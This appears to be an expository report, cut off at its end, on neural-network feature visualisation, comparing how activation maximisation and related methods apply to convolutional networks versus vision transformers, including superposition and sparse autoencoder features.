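# Feature visualisation across convolutional and transformer networks: what carries over and what can be compared

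## What feature visualisation is, and how convolutional and transformer networks differ

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for studying neural networks that process images or video. A researcher picks part of a trained network and synthesises an input that activates it strongly, hoping the result will show what that part responds to. A part that responds to curves should yield a picture full of curves, and the output for "bell pepper" should yield something like a bell pepper. The idea goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, who tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images.

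Most of the well-known pictures since then come from convolutional networks, the dominant design in image recognition through the 2010s. Many newer vision systems are transformers, which process images quite differently. The technique, or the conclusions people have drawn from it, may not carry over to them.

### The objective and one optimisation run

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which uses simple arithmetic to compute new numbers from those of the layer before. For an image, the input is the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel, and the last layer might give one score per category. The numbers inside the network are called activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer computes its numbers. This report uses "unit" for whatever someone chooses to visualise: a single neuron, a channel (one filter's responses across the whole image), a class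 score, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons).

Write a(x) for the unit's activation on input x. Feature visualisation looks for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

which is the input that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty that grows as x departs from what natural images look like, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a class score for a(x) and the sum of squared pixel values for R(x). The formula has hardly changed since, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) still states the goal this way.

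For a deep network nobody can solve this with pen and paper, so researchers climb towards a solution by gradient ascent. This basic form, activation maximisation, uses the same machinery as training with the roles swapped: the weights stay frozen and the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set out the loop:

1. Start from x₀, an image of random pixel values.
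2. Run the image forward through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Work out, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient ∂a/∂x. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied layer by layer from the unit back to the pixels, delivers all of them in one pass.
4. Move the image a small step in that direction, and a small step away from whatever the penalty dislikes: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ, where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes.
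5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising or the steps run out.

The number of steps varies a good deal between real runs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that made the technique popular, used 2,560 per image. A deep network's activation has many local peaks, so the search could in principle end somewhere different every time. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most gave roughly the same pattern. This consistency is convenient, but it can hide part of what a unit responds to. CaffeNet, a widely studied convolutional classifier, has a unit that responds to both human faces and lion faces, and a search that keeps reaching the same peak may only ever show one of them.

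One case does have an exact solution. Suppose the unit is a single linear filter, so that it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results: a(x) = w·x. Brightening the image would raise this forever, so fix the input's length at ‖x‖ = 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·x can't exceed ‖w‖‖x‖ = ‖w‖, and x reaches this limit exactly when it points the same way as w. Hence

x* = w / ‖w‖

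With two pixels and w = (3, 4), the filter has length 5, and the best input of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. Putting all the brightness into the second pixel gives only 4. The best input is therefore a picture of the filter. Replacing the fixed length with a penalty R(x) = ‖x‖² gives w/(2λ), the same picture at a different contrast.

### Why deeper units yield noise

This result holds only for the first layer. For a unit in the second layer, Erhan and colleagues show that the gradient is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, where the weights depend partly on how strongly each first-layer unit can still respond to changes in the current image. The direction of ascent therefore changes with the image, and each further layer complicates it more. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output with no penalty, they got coloured static that CaffeNet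 classified as a bell pepper.

Static of this kind is "high-frequency", meaning that intensity changes sharply from one pixel to the next. It appears partly because training only shapes a network's behaviour on natural images. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes networks as essentially "unspecified" on other images. CaffeNet takes 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Nearly every combination of those numbers looks like static to a person, and nothing prevents gradient ascent from producing one. Slightly changing each number in the direction that raises the activation can also add up to a large increase, even though no single change is visible. Adversarial examples, images altered almost imperceptibly so that a network mislabels them, exploit the same weakness.

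The architecture also contributes to the noise. Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through, using strided convolutions, which skip positions, and pooling, which merges them. Olah and colleagues found that each of these operations creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but said they didn't fully understand the noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same artefacts from unpenalised optimisation. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the technique to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. Every channel they tried collapsed into high-frequency noise unless the search began from a plausible image.

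A high activation does not guarantee a coherent picture. One channel in that diffusion model normally peaks between 3 and 5. The optimiser drove it to 14.3, but the resulting pictures were jumbles of eyes, noses, paws and fur.

This is why the objective includes the penalty R(x), or more generally a prior, meaning any constraint that keeps the synthesised input close to natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for the distribution of images that reaches a required average activation while departing from p as little as possible (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The solution is proportional to p(x)·exp(βa(x)), where β grows with the activation required. Taking the logarithm and dividing by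 β shows that the most probable image under this distribution is the one that maximises a(x) + (1/β) log p(x). This is the general objective with λ = 1/β and an ideal prior, R(x) = −log p(x). Nobody can write down p, so every practical prior, from blurring to a learned image generator, is a substitute for it.

### Inversion, retrieval and attribution

Three other methods produce pictures that are easy to confuse with activation maximisation.

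Model inversion also synthesises an input, but it matches a target instead of maximising an activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi record a layer's activations Φ₀ on a real photograph, then search for a new image x that minimises ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² plus a prior that penalises unnatural images. Where the new image differs from the photograph, either the layer has discarded information or the prior has filled it in badly. They found that several layers of convolutional networks keep photographically accurate information about the original. The target can also be a class score.

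In retrieval, a researcher runs a large collection of real images through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. Because the images are real, they are readable, but they can be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a unit that fires on a bird sitting on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The collection may not contain an image that would settle which. Synthesised images can also mislead, and retrieved images can help correct the error. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose synthesised image looks like the top of a dog's head. The real images that activated it included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, which fits a fur detector much better than a head detector.

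An attribution map shows where in an input the evidence for an output lies. The simplest is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which displays the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel of a photograph. This is the same gradient as in step 3 of the loop. The saliency map uses it once, on a real image, while feature visualisation starts from noise and follows it for hundreds or thousands of steps. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe attribution as showing "where" and feature visualisation as showing "what".

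In practice people combine these methods. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, synthesised an image for one transformer unit and guessed from it that the unit responds to gravel. The real image that activated the unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road, so the unit could have been responding to either. A map of the unit's activation across that photograph highlighted the gravel but not the lizard.

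### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, for example three positions by three, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel, and a layer has many filters (64 in the first layer of the network that Simonyan and colleagues used, 256 in the next). A neuron is one position in one channel. Because all positions share the filter's weights, a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place. Visualising a channel means maximising its activation over all positions together, which is how Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures.

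Each neuron depends only on a limited region of the input, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of this region for a plain stack of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of positions its filter moves at a time. Three layers of width-3 filters with stride 1 give r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has stride 2, the later terms double and r = 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. Pixels outside the receptive field have a gradient of exactly zero, so when the target is a single neuron in an early layer, optimisation changes only a small patch of the starting noise.

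Pixels within a unit's receptive field don't all influence it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that, for simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The effective part of the field widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field widens in proportion to the number of layers. Training enlarges the effective part somewhat.

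### Vision transformers

The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers in the "Base" model, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch, and the network uses only this token for the final classification.

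The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with the same two parts. The first is attention, where tokens exchange information. Karim and Wildes (2023) explain in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* that every token yields a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with every token's key gives a set of weights, and the token receives the weighted average of all the values. The second part is the feed-forward layer, which handles each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768.

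In a transformer block, the attention and feed-forward layers each have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Each layer therefore adjusts the token's representation instead of replacing it. Many convolutional networks, including the ResNet family, also have residual connections.

Attention lets any patch influence any other, so a transformer neuron can have the whole image as its receptive field from the first block on. However, Ghiasi and colleagues found that activations in trained transformers stay tied to their own patches until the last block. When they kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks, accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell only from 84.2% to 78.6%, which suggests that the network pools information from the whole image mostly at the end.

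A transformer also has no channels in the convolutional sense. The nearest equivalent is one entry of the vector, say the 40th number, taken across all patches, and Ghiasi and colleagues maximise its sum. Retrieval needs adapting too, because early features often fire on a single patch and a viewer then learns very little from a whole photograph. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 paper, therefore shows the most activating patches.

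The noise problem also affects vision transformers. Fel and colleagues found that images synthesised to maximise a vision transformer's class scores held far more high-frequency energy than natural images. The model has no pooling layers and divides its image into patches only once, so repeated striding and pooling can't fully explain the noise.

### Two separate questions

People comparing pictures from a convolutional network and a transformer tend to confuse two questions. One is whether the method produces readable images on the new architecture at all. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the same procedure to different parts of the same transformer and got static for queries, keys and values, but recognisable pictures for the wide hidden stage of the feed-forward layer. Someone who had tested only the keys might have concluded that transformers learn nothing a person could recognise.

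Differences between the images may reflect differences in what the networks learned, but they might equally come from the prior, the optimiser's settings or the choice of unit. Readability doesn't help much in identifying the cause. Zhou and colleagues treat it as separate from faithfulness, because an image can look natural and still fail to activate the feature it is supposed to explain.

*SpiderNets* (2025), a study of networks that predict how much fear a picture will cause, confuses visualising internal units with visualising a network's output. It presents images synthesised to maximise a ResNet's fear score but leaves out transformers "due to non-comparable token-level feature spaces". That is a fair concern when comparing internal units, but the study maximised the final fear score, which a transformer trained on the same task also produces.

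## Why published visualisations come from a few models

Like other studies, the fear-prediction study shows one kind of network and leaves out another. Stergiou and Deligiannis (2023) complained in *Leaping Into Memories* that researchers had "largely neglected" whether their methods generalise across architectures, and had visualised only a small subset of models. Their paper is about video networks, but the complaint also applies to image networks.

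### The networks in the papers

Many of the best-known images come from a single convolutional network, Google's image classifier GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). *Feature Visualization* visualises only GoogLeNet. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which combines synthesised images with attribution in interactive diagrams, uses it for all its demonstrations. Carter (2019) also used GoogLeNet as the example when presenting the activation atlas, a map of a whole layer that groups similar activations and synthesises an image for each group.

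In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people predict how a unit responds when a square patch hides part of a photograph. In reviewing earlier work, they cited nine studies of InceptionV1 and three of other networks. They also used InceptionV1, and suggested extending the experiment to other networks.

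Recent papers have mostly moved on from InceptionV1, but several still use only one network each. Zhou and colleagues test their method on DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) study the human brain. Both use a model that predicts brain activity from a network's activations to synthesise images that should strongly excite a chosen part of the cortex. The first uses Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The second uses V-JEPA 2, a video transformer, but synthesises only still images. One good network may be enough for studying the brain, but these studies don't show how well the technique works on other networks.

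Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people images synthesised from six networks. All six are vision transformers of the same basic design, five of them in the "Base" size, and they differ mainly in their training. The sample therefore covers a broad range of training methods but a very narrow range of architectures.

### Why researchers stay with one network

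Feature visualisation takes a lot of tuning. The images in *Feature Visualization* depend on a learning rate, 16 pixels of padding, two rounds of random shifting (up to 16 pixels, then up to 8), five scale factors between 0.95 and 1.05, and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The article acknowledges that these settings make it hard to fairly compare even two versions of the method. Ghiasi and colleagues settled on quite different settings for vision transformers, with 400 steps instead of 2,560, shifts of up to 32 pixels, and random noise that fades out during the run.

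Stergiou and Deligiannis tuned three settings separately for each of their sixteen video networks, trying five values for each setting. The best weight for the priors was 7.5 times as high for one convolutional network as for another. Settings tuned for one network may therefore give poor images on a new one, and researchers can easily leave the new network out of their paper.

The software also made InceptionV1 the easiest choice. Lucid, the library that implements the techniques in *Feature Visualization*, loads InceptionV1 in its tutorial. Lucent, which adapts Lucid to PyTorch, does the same in its quick-start example. But Lucid also offered a common interface to 27 vision models, and its documentation stressed the importance of trying experiments on several. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, now lists Lucid as archived, with its last update in February 2023. Some newer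 tools start from other networks. *Prisma* (2025), for example, is a toolkit for recording and analysing the activations of image and video transformers.

Published atlases gave people another reason to keep using the same models. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix showing GoogLeNet channels from layers 3a to 5b, so anyone could look up a unit in those layers without synthesising images. In 2020 OpenAI's *Microscope* did the same for a small set of vision networks (eight or nine; the announcement gives both numbers).

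To show how findings about one network build on each other, the announcement also gives the example of a researcher who proposes that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network assembles it from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. Anyone who wants to check or extend this claim needs the same network with the same weights. OpenAI defended the narrow focus by comparing these networks to model organisms, the few species that biologists study in great detail. This is a good argument for studying some networks thoroughly. But unless all networks learn much the same features, a finding in one still has to be checked in others, just as a biologist has to check whether a finding in fruit flies holds in mice.

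Some methods don't run on every network. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each channel by its mean and variance and stores running averages of both from training. DeepInversion, a model inversion method from 2020, uses these stored averages as a summary of the network's activations on real images, and optimises the synthesised image to match them. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation instead, which computes fresh values for every input and stores none, so they lack the averages DeepInversion needs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) therefore describes it as incompatible with vision transformers. Stergiou and Deligiannis took the averages from a verifier network, a second network that helps to regularise the result. This allows the network under study to be of any type, but the verifier still needs batch normalisation.

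Computing time is a weaker explanation, at least for images. Ghiasi and colleagues needed at most 90 seconds per visualisation on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and Görgün and colleagues report about 40 seconds for a class image. At 90 seconds each, visualising a dozen units from each of ten networks would take three hours. Computing time becomes a serious obstacle only for someone who wants to visualise every unit. The feed-forward layers of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 have 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden units, which would take about 920 hours at the same rate. OpenAI likewise put the computing time for systematically visualising networks at hundreds of GPU-hours.

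Video takes far more computing time. Stergiou and Deligiannis update each synthesised video 2,000 times. They measured 0.83 seconds for a forward pass and 1.2 seconds for a backward pass, using eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels and a 3D version of ResNet-50, or roughly 68 minutes per video. A variant of the network that handles space and time in separate steps would need about 2.6 hours. Their networks had learned to recognise 400 human actions, and synthesising one video per action would take 19 days even with the faster network.

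Authors also choose which images to print. A caption in *Feature Visualization* describes the directions it shows as "hand-picked for interpretability", and Zimmermann and colleagues mention doubts about how representative the appealing images in publications are. The same preference for interpretability can affect which network a paper uses. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* chose GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though its authors were still investigating why. An atlas that shows every unit prevents hand-picking within a network, but not in the choice of network.

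*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) takes more care over this. It applies Ghiasi and colleagues' technique to several foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, and shows randomly sampled neurons. For comparison, it includes images from a vision transformer with random weights. If the untrained network had produced the same patterns, they could not have come from anything the trained networks had learned.

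Even with images from several networks, researchers have lacked a good way to score them. Colin and colleagues think little work compares how interpretable different vision models are because earlier tests could not place the models on a common, reliable scale.

### Studies that cover more networks

Ghiasi and colleagues conducted the broadest study of image networks here, with an appendix that covers 38 pretrained transformers from seven families. Ten are Swin models, six each are DeiT, PiT and Twins models, and the rest are CoaT, ConViT and original vision transformers. Most of the paper's demonstrations still come from ViT-B/16, and the appendix is there to check that the method works on other models.

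Other studies use fewer networks but include both convolutional networks and transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write that generalising the technique across architectures "remains underexplored". They ran the same 1,000-step procedure on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2). Görgün and colleagues used three convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt-base) and two large vision transformers that differ in patch size. Four or five networks that include both types are more useful for comparing convolutional networks with transformers than 38 transformers are.

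### What a small sample can show

Suppose a method fails on a fraction p of all architectures, and a researcher tries it on n of them, drawn independently and at random. The chance that it works on all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run of successes would be surprising. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

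For n = 3 the bound is 63%. A method that fails on 63% of architectures still has a 5% chance of working on all three, so three successes can't rule out a method that fails more often than it works. The bound falls to 28% for n = 9 and 17% for n = 16. Getting it below 5% takes 59 architectures with no failures.

These figures are valid only if every network is a separate piece of evidence, which is rarely true. The six PiT models in Ghiasi and colleagues' appendix are three sizes of one design, each with and without distillation (training a network to imitate another). The ten Swin models differ in size, input resolution and training data. If a method works on one of them, it will probably work on the other nine, so testing the others adds little evidence. In the extreme case, all variants of a design succeed or fail together, and n should be the number of designs. The table shows how much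 this changes the figures, assuming the method worked on every network in the study.

| Study | Networks | Upper bound on failure rate | Designs | Upper bound counting designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Cangelosi | 4 | 53% | 4 | 53% |
| Görgün and colleagues | 5 | 45% | 4 | 53% |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 | 39% | 1 | 95% |
| Stergiou and Deligiannis | 16 | 17% | 9 | 28% |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | 38 | 8% | 7 | 35% |

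The true value probably lies between the two bounds. When designs are counted instead of networks, the 38 image transformers are weaker evidence than the 16 video networks. Even nine designs may be too high a count for the video study, because three are versions of ResNet-50 and two are versions of a transformer called MViT. Counting each of these groups as one design leaves six designs and gives a bound of 39%.

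The other assumption, that networks are drawn at random, is harder to repair. Researchers use networks that are popular, that anyone can download, and that gave good images in the past. They often develop a method on the same networks they later report. They can also leave out failures, and omitting even a few changes the odds a lot. If a method fails on half of all architectures, three random draws would all succeed one time in eight. But a researcher who tries six architectures has a 42/64 chance, or about two in three, of finding at least three that work, and can then publish only three successes. Readers would see the same results either way. Nothing in the studies above suggests that researchers did this deliberately, but leaving out a network because its images "need more tuning" has the same effect.

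It is also unclear what the sample should represent. Nobody has a list of all architectures to sample from, and a bound for 2022 designs may not hold for 2026 designs. Ghiasi and colleagues' 38 networks can't give a failure rate for convolutional networks. Most papers also judge success by eye, so two researchers could disagree about whether a method had failed.

The method in *Feature Visualization* gave clear images on GoogLeNet, but one success leaves an upper bound of 95% on its failure rate across networks. When Görgün and colleagues ran it on ResNet50 and ViT-L-32, they got repetitive patterns that were hard to interpret.

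## Which parts of a network can be visualised

When a method produces poor images on a transformer, as the one in *Feature Visualization* did for Görgün and colleagues, the cause may be the method or the choice of unit. Most researchers visualise channels by default in a convolutional network, but a transformer has several candidate units, none of which corresponds exactly to a channel.

### What a transformer has instead of channels

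A channel is a natural unit partly because a high value means the same thing anywhere in the image, and partly because a nonlinear function acts on each channel separately. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The transformer's closest match to a convolutional channel is one entry of the token vector across all patches, but the two differ when the response depends on position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes features in a vision transformer's early layers that fire on a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows. Activation maximisation would be of little use for these features, because changing the image hardly changes their response. The paper also describes a detector for L-shaped corners that responds when the corner lines up with the patch grid, but not when the same corner falls across several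 patches. A convolutional filter that moves one pixel at a time would detect the corner in either place.

Researchers can also visualise the entries of the queries, keys and values, and the entries of the feed-forward layer's hidden stage. The hidden-stage entries, or feed-forward neurons, have just passed through GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Researchers call the token vector the residual stream because every layer adds its output to it. They can also visualise the class outputs at the end of the network, or train a second model to find useful directions in any of these spaces.

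| Candidate unit | Number in ViT-B/16 | What fixes its direction | Nearest convolutional counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of a query, key or value | 768 of each per block | Nothing in the architecture | None |
| Entry of the residual stream | 768 per layer | Nothing in theory, training to some extent | Loosely, a channel |
| Feed-forward neuron | 3,072 per block | GELU acts on each one separately | A channel after its nonlinear function |
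| Class output | 1,000 for ImageNet | The training labels | The same class output |
| Learned direction | Chosen by the researcher | The second model's training | A direction learned the same way |

Only the class outputs are designed to mean the same thing in both architectures. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the raw class score zᵢ rather than the class probability, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The probability can rise simply because the other scores fall, in which case the image needn't contain much of class i.

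### How Ghiasi and colleagues visualise a vision transformer

In 2022 Ghiasi and colleagues worked out which internal candidates give readable images. Write Aₚ(x) for the chosen entry of patch p's vector, in a chosen layer, on image x. They add this number up over all patches,

L(x) = Σₚ Aₚ(x)

and then look for

x* = arg max Σₖ [ L(aₖ(x)) − λ TV(aₖ(x)) ]

TV is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it discourages static. Its weight is small (λ = 0.00005). Each aₖ is a random alteration of the image. At every step the researchers make eight copies, shift them, add noise, offset each copy's colours and rescale those colours by a factor between about 0.37 and 2.7. A pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position and colour will score badly on most copies, so the combined gradient favours patterns that still excite the unit after these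 changes.

This procedure produced static for queries, keys and values, and the static looked much the same in early and deep blocks. The inputs to the attention layers, which also have 768 entries, produced roughly meaningful images in early blocks but not in deeper ones. The images for feed-forward neurons progressed with depth from edges and textures to parts and then to whole objects, as they do in convolutional networks.

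A recognisable image can still suggest the wrong label for a neuron. Ghiasi and colleagues also visualised CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For one of its neurons, the synthesised image showed a crowd of people, but the real images that activated it most showed many copies of other objects. The neuron seems to respond to repetition, whether of people or of other objects.

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the failures to width. They think the network packs more than 768 features into 768 numbers, so that each number mixes several concepts, while the wider hidden stage has room to keep them apart. This is still a hypothesis because, although the wide stage gave better images in their experiments, the two stages differ in more than width, and they did not vary width on its own.

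Images of the same entry in the residual stream can look similar in successive layers because residual connections carry its value forward. Similar images from five neighbouring layers may therefore amount to one finding rather than five.

### Why a sum over patches is a workable target

Adding up an entry over all patches makes most sense if each patch's number describes what is in that patch. Attention doesn't guarantee this.

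Ghiasi and colleagues covered parts of images to test whether each patch's activity depends on its own content. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most and counted a patch as active if its value exceeded 0.5. They blacked out the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones. If every active patch depends on its own content, covering 30% of them should remove about 30% of the activity, and the results should fall on a straight line. The results fell on that line in every layer except the last.

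In the test that kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks, accuracy fell only from 84.20% to 78.61%. The researchers inserted a token in block 12 that they had computed without any image, so it had to gather everything about the picture in that one block. In another experiment, they left the network intact and applied its final classifier, which normally reads only the class token, to the final output for single patches, without retraining. Accuracy averaged 75.75% across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. A single patch of the image is far too small to identify most objects, so by the end of the network nearly every patch's output must hold information about the whole image.

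Before the last block, the sum behaves much like the sum over a convolutional channel. Each patch's term depends mainly on that patch's pixels, so optimisation can fill the image with the preferred pattern without anyone choosing a target patch. If activity depended on distant patches, the terms would push the same pixels towards different values. In the last block, all 196 patches hold roughly the same information. One feature there that responds to shopping carts, for example, activates almost evenly across the image. The sum is therefore close to 196 times a single number. Optimisation can still maximise it, but the result describes the whole image.

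Later work puts the start of the mixing somewhat earlier, at least in a different model. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied learned features in CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 blocks. They used attribution to find which patches cause a feature to fire, and compared these with the patches where it fires. One feature, which they named "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, but the cause was a frowning face and spilled pills. Among the 100 features per layer that they inspected by hand, such mismatches were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22.

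Even in that layer, most features were local, so the sum remains a reasonable target. Mismatches also matter less for synthesised images than for activation maps, because gradient ascent changes whichever pixels raise the activation, wherever they are. An activation map of the "Despair" feature would highlight the floor.

### Superposition

Superposition is the idea that a layer can hold more features than it has numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. One of them had to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

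The pentagon works because the features rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72° = 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. On the other two it registers as cos 144° = −0.81, which ReLU removes. This arrangement lets the network store more features, but some interference remains. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

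The same pentagon shows how superposition affects a visualisation. If a neuron's axis points along one of the five features, that feature contributes 1 to the neuron's activation and its two neighbours contribute 0.31 each, so the best input is mostly that feature, with traces of its neighbours. If the axis lies midway between two features, both contribute cos 36° = 0.81, and the best input is an even mixture of the two. The second visualisation would be much harder to read, even though the network has stored the five features equally well in both cases.

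Whether features line up with single neurons depends partly on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis if something in the network makes those axes special. ReLU does this because rotating the axes would change what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45° to (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Convolutional channels and feed-forward neurons therefore form privileged bases, which encourages features to align with them but doesn't ensure it.

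No nonlinear function acts on the entries of the residual stream individually. If the whole stream were rotated and the reverse rotation applied to the weights that read from it, the entries would be completely different but the network's output would be the same. Queries and keys can also be rotated within each attention head (a group of entries that attention compares separately), because attention uses them only through the dot product q·k, which does not change when both vectors are rotated in the same way.

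This suggests that Ghiasi and colleagues may have got static from the keys because an entry of a key is an arbitrary direction, and that width may have had little to do with it. Visualising random directions in the 3,072-dimensional hidden stage could separate the two explanations, since it would preserve the width but lose the special axes. Ghiasi and colleagues report no such test.

Residual-stream entries are not completely arbitrary in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the effect in 12 language models. They paired each unit in one model with the most correlated unit in another, then checked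 the correlation on new sentences. When they repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop appeared in every pair of models, but it was tiny, and a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise found that DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, two families of vision transformers trained without labels, matched better when it allowed rotations. An entry of the residual stream is therefore a slightly better unit than a random direction, but probably not a good one.

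### Learned directions from sparse autoencoders

If the network's own axes don't line up with its features, a researcher can try to learn the right directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small model that takes an activation vector h, such as a token's 768 numbers, and computes

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b)), ĥ = W₂z + b

where z has many more entries than h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ resemble h. The second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. The autoencoder therefore rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few columns of W₂, a dictionary that may hold thousands. Each entry of z is a feature we can visualise. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

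Feature visualisation works on an autoencoder feature as it does on any other unit, except that the gradient passes back through the autoencoder before it enters the network. *ADAPT* (2026) maximises autoencoder features this way in language models, where the optimised input is a text prompt.

The residual replacement study is the most thorough test of these features in vision transformers. It trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of a ViT-B/16 classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each layer, raters judged 640 displays without knowing whether each showed a feature or a raw neuron, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether they could interpret it. Both the authors and 16 students with no background in the field rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers,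 where some features respond to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. The authors also annotated 200 features in each layer of all three models, about 6,600 in total.

For feature visualisation, this result needs two qualifications. The raters saw real images and patches instead of synthesised ones, because synthesised images tend to be harder to interpret in vision transformers. And since the autoencoders read the residual stream, the raw neurons in the comparison were presumably entries of that stream, which are an easier baseline to beat than the feed-forward neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues found readable. Still, the result counts against width as a full explanation, because people could interpret many directions in a residual stream only 768 numbers wide.

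A second test in the study did not use raters. For each of 1,500 images, it kept only the most important units in each layer and measured how much of the class score remained, averaged over different numbers of units kept. In the classifier, keeping features preserved 94.1% of the score, while keeping neurons preserved 61.4%. The gap was wider in DINOv2 (85.1% against 42.8%) and CLIP (82.3% against 32.4%).

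The study cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so an autoencoder's dictionary is not simply a list of what the network contains. The dictionary also omits whatever falls in the unexplained variance.

### The problem of equivalent units

Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer requires deciding which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. A poor choice can create a misleading difference, as comparing a ResNet's channels with a vision transformer's keys would.

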